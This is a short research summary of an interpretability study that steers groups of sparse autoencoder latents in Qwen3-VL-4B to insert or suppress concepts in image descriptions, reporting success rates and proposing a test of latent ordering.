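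*SAE++* tests how groups of related latents, such as those for tables, affect the way Qwen3-VL-4B describes images. The researchers strengthened or suppressed whole groups on 1,000 image-concept pairs and had four language models judge the descriptions. Groups from a nested dictionary inserted the intended concept in 41% of cases, compared with 11% for random concepts and 71% for groups from the study's own design. They suppressed it in 24% of cases, compared with 12% for random concepts and 40% for the study's own design.

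The groups from the nested dictionary therefore influence what the model writes, though less than those from a design that learns its groups directly. Because the researchers changed all the latents in a group together, the experiment doesn't compare an early latent with a late one. To test the order, researchers could switch off an "animal" latent from an early block and a "bird" latent from a later one in separate runs. If the dictionary's order matches the model's computation, removing "animal" should disturb predictions about all kinds of animals but not the choice between birds and mammals, and removing "bird" should mainly affect that choice.
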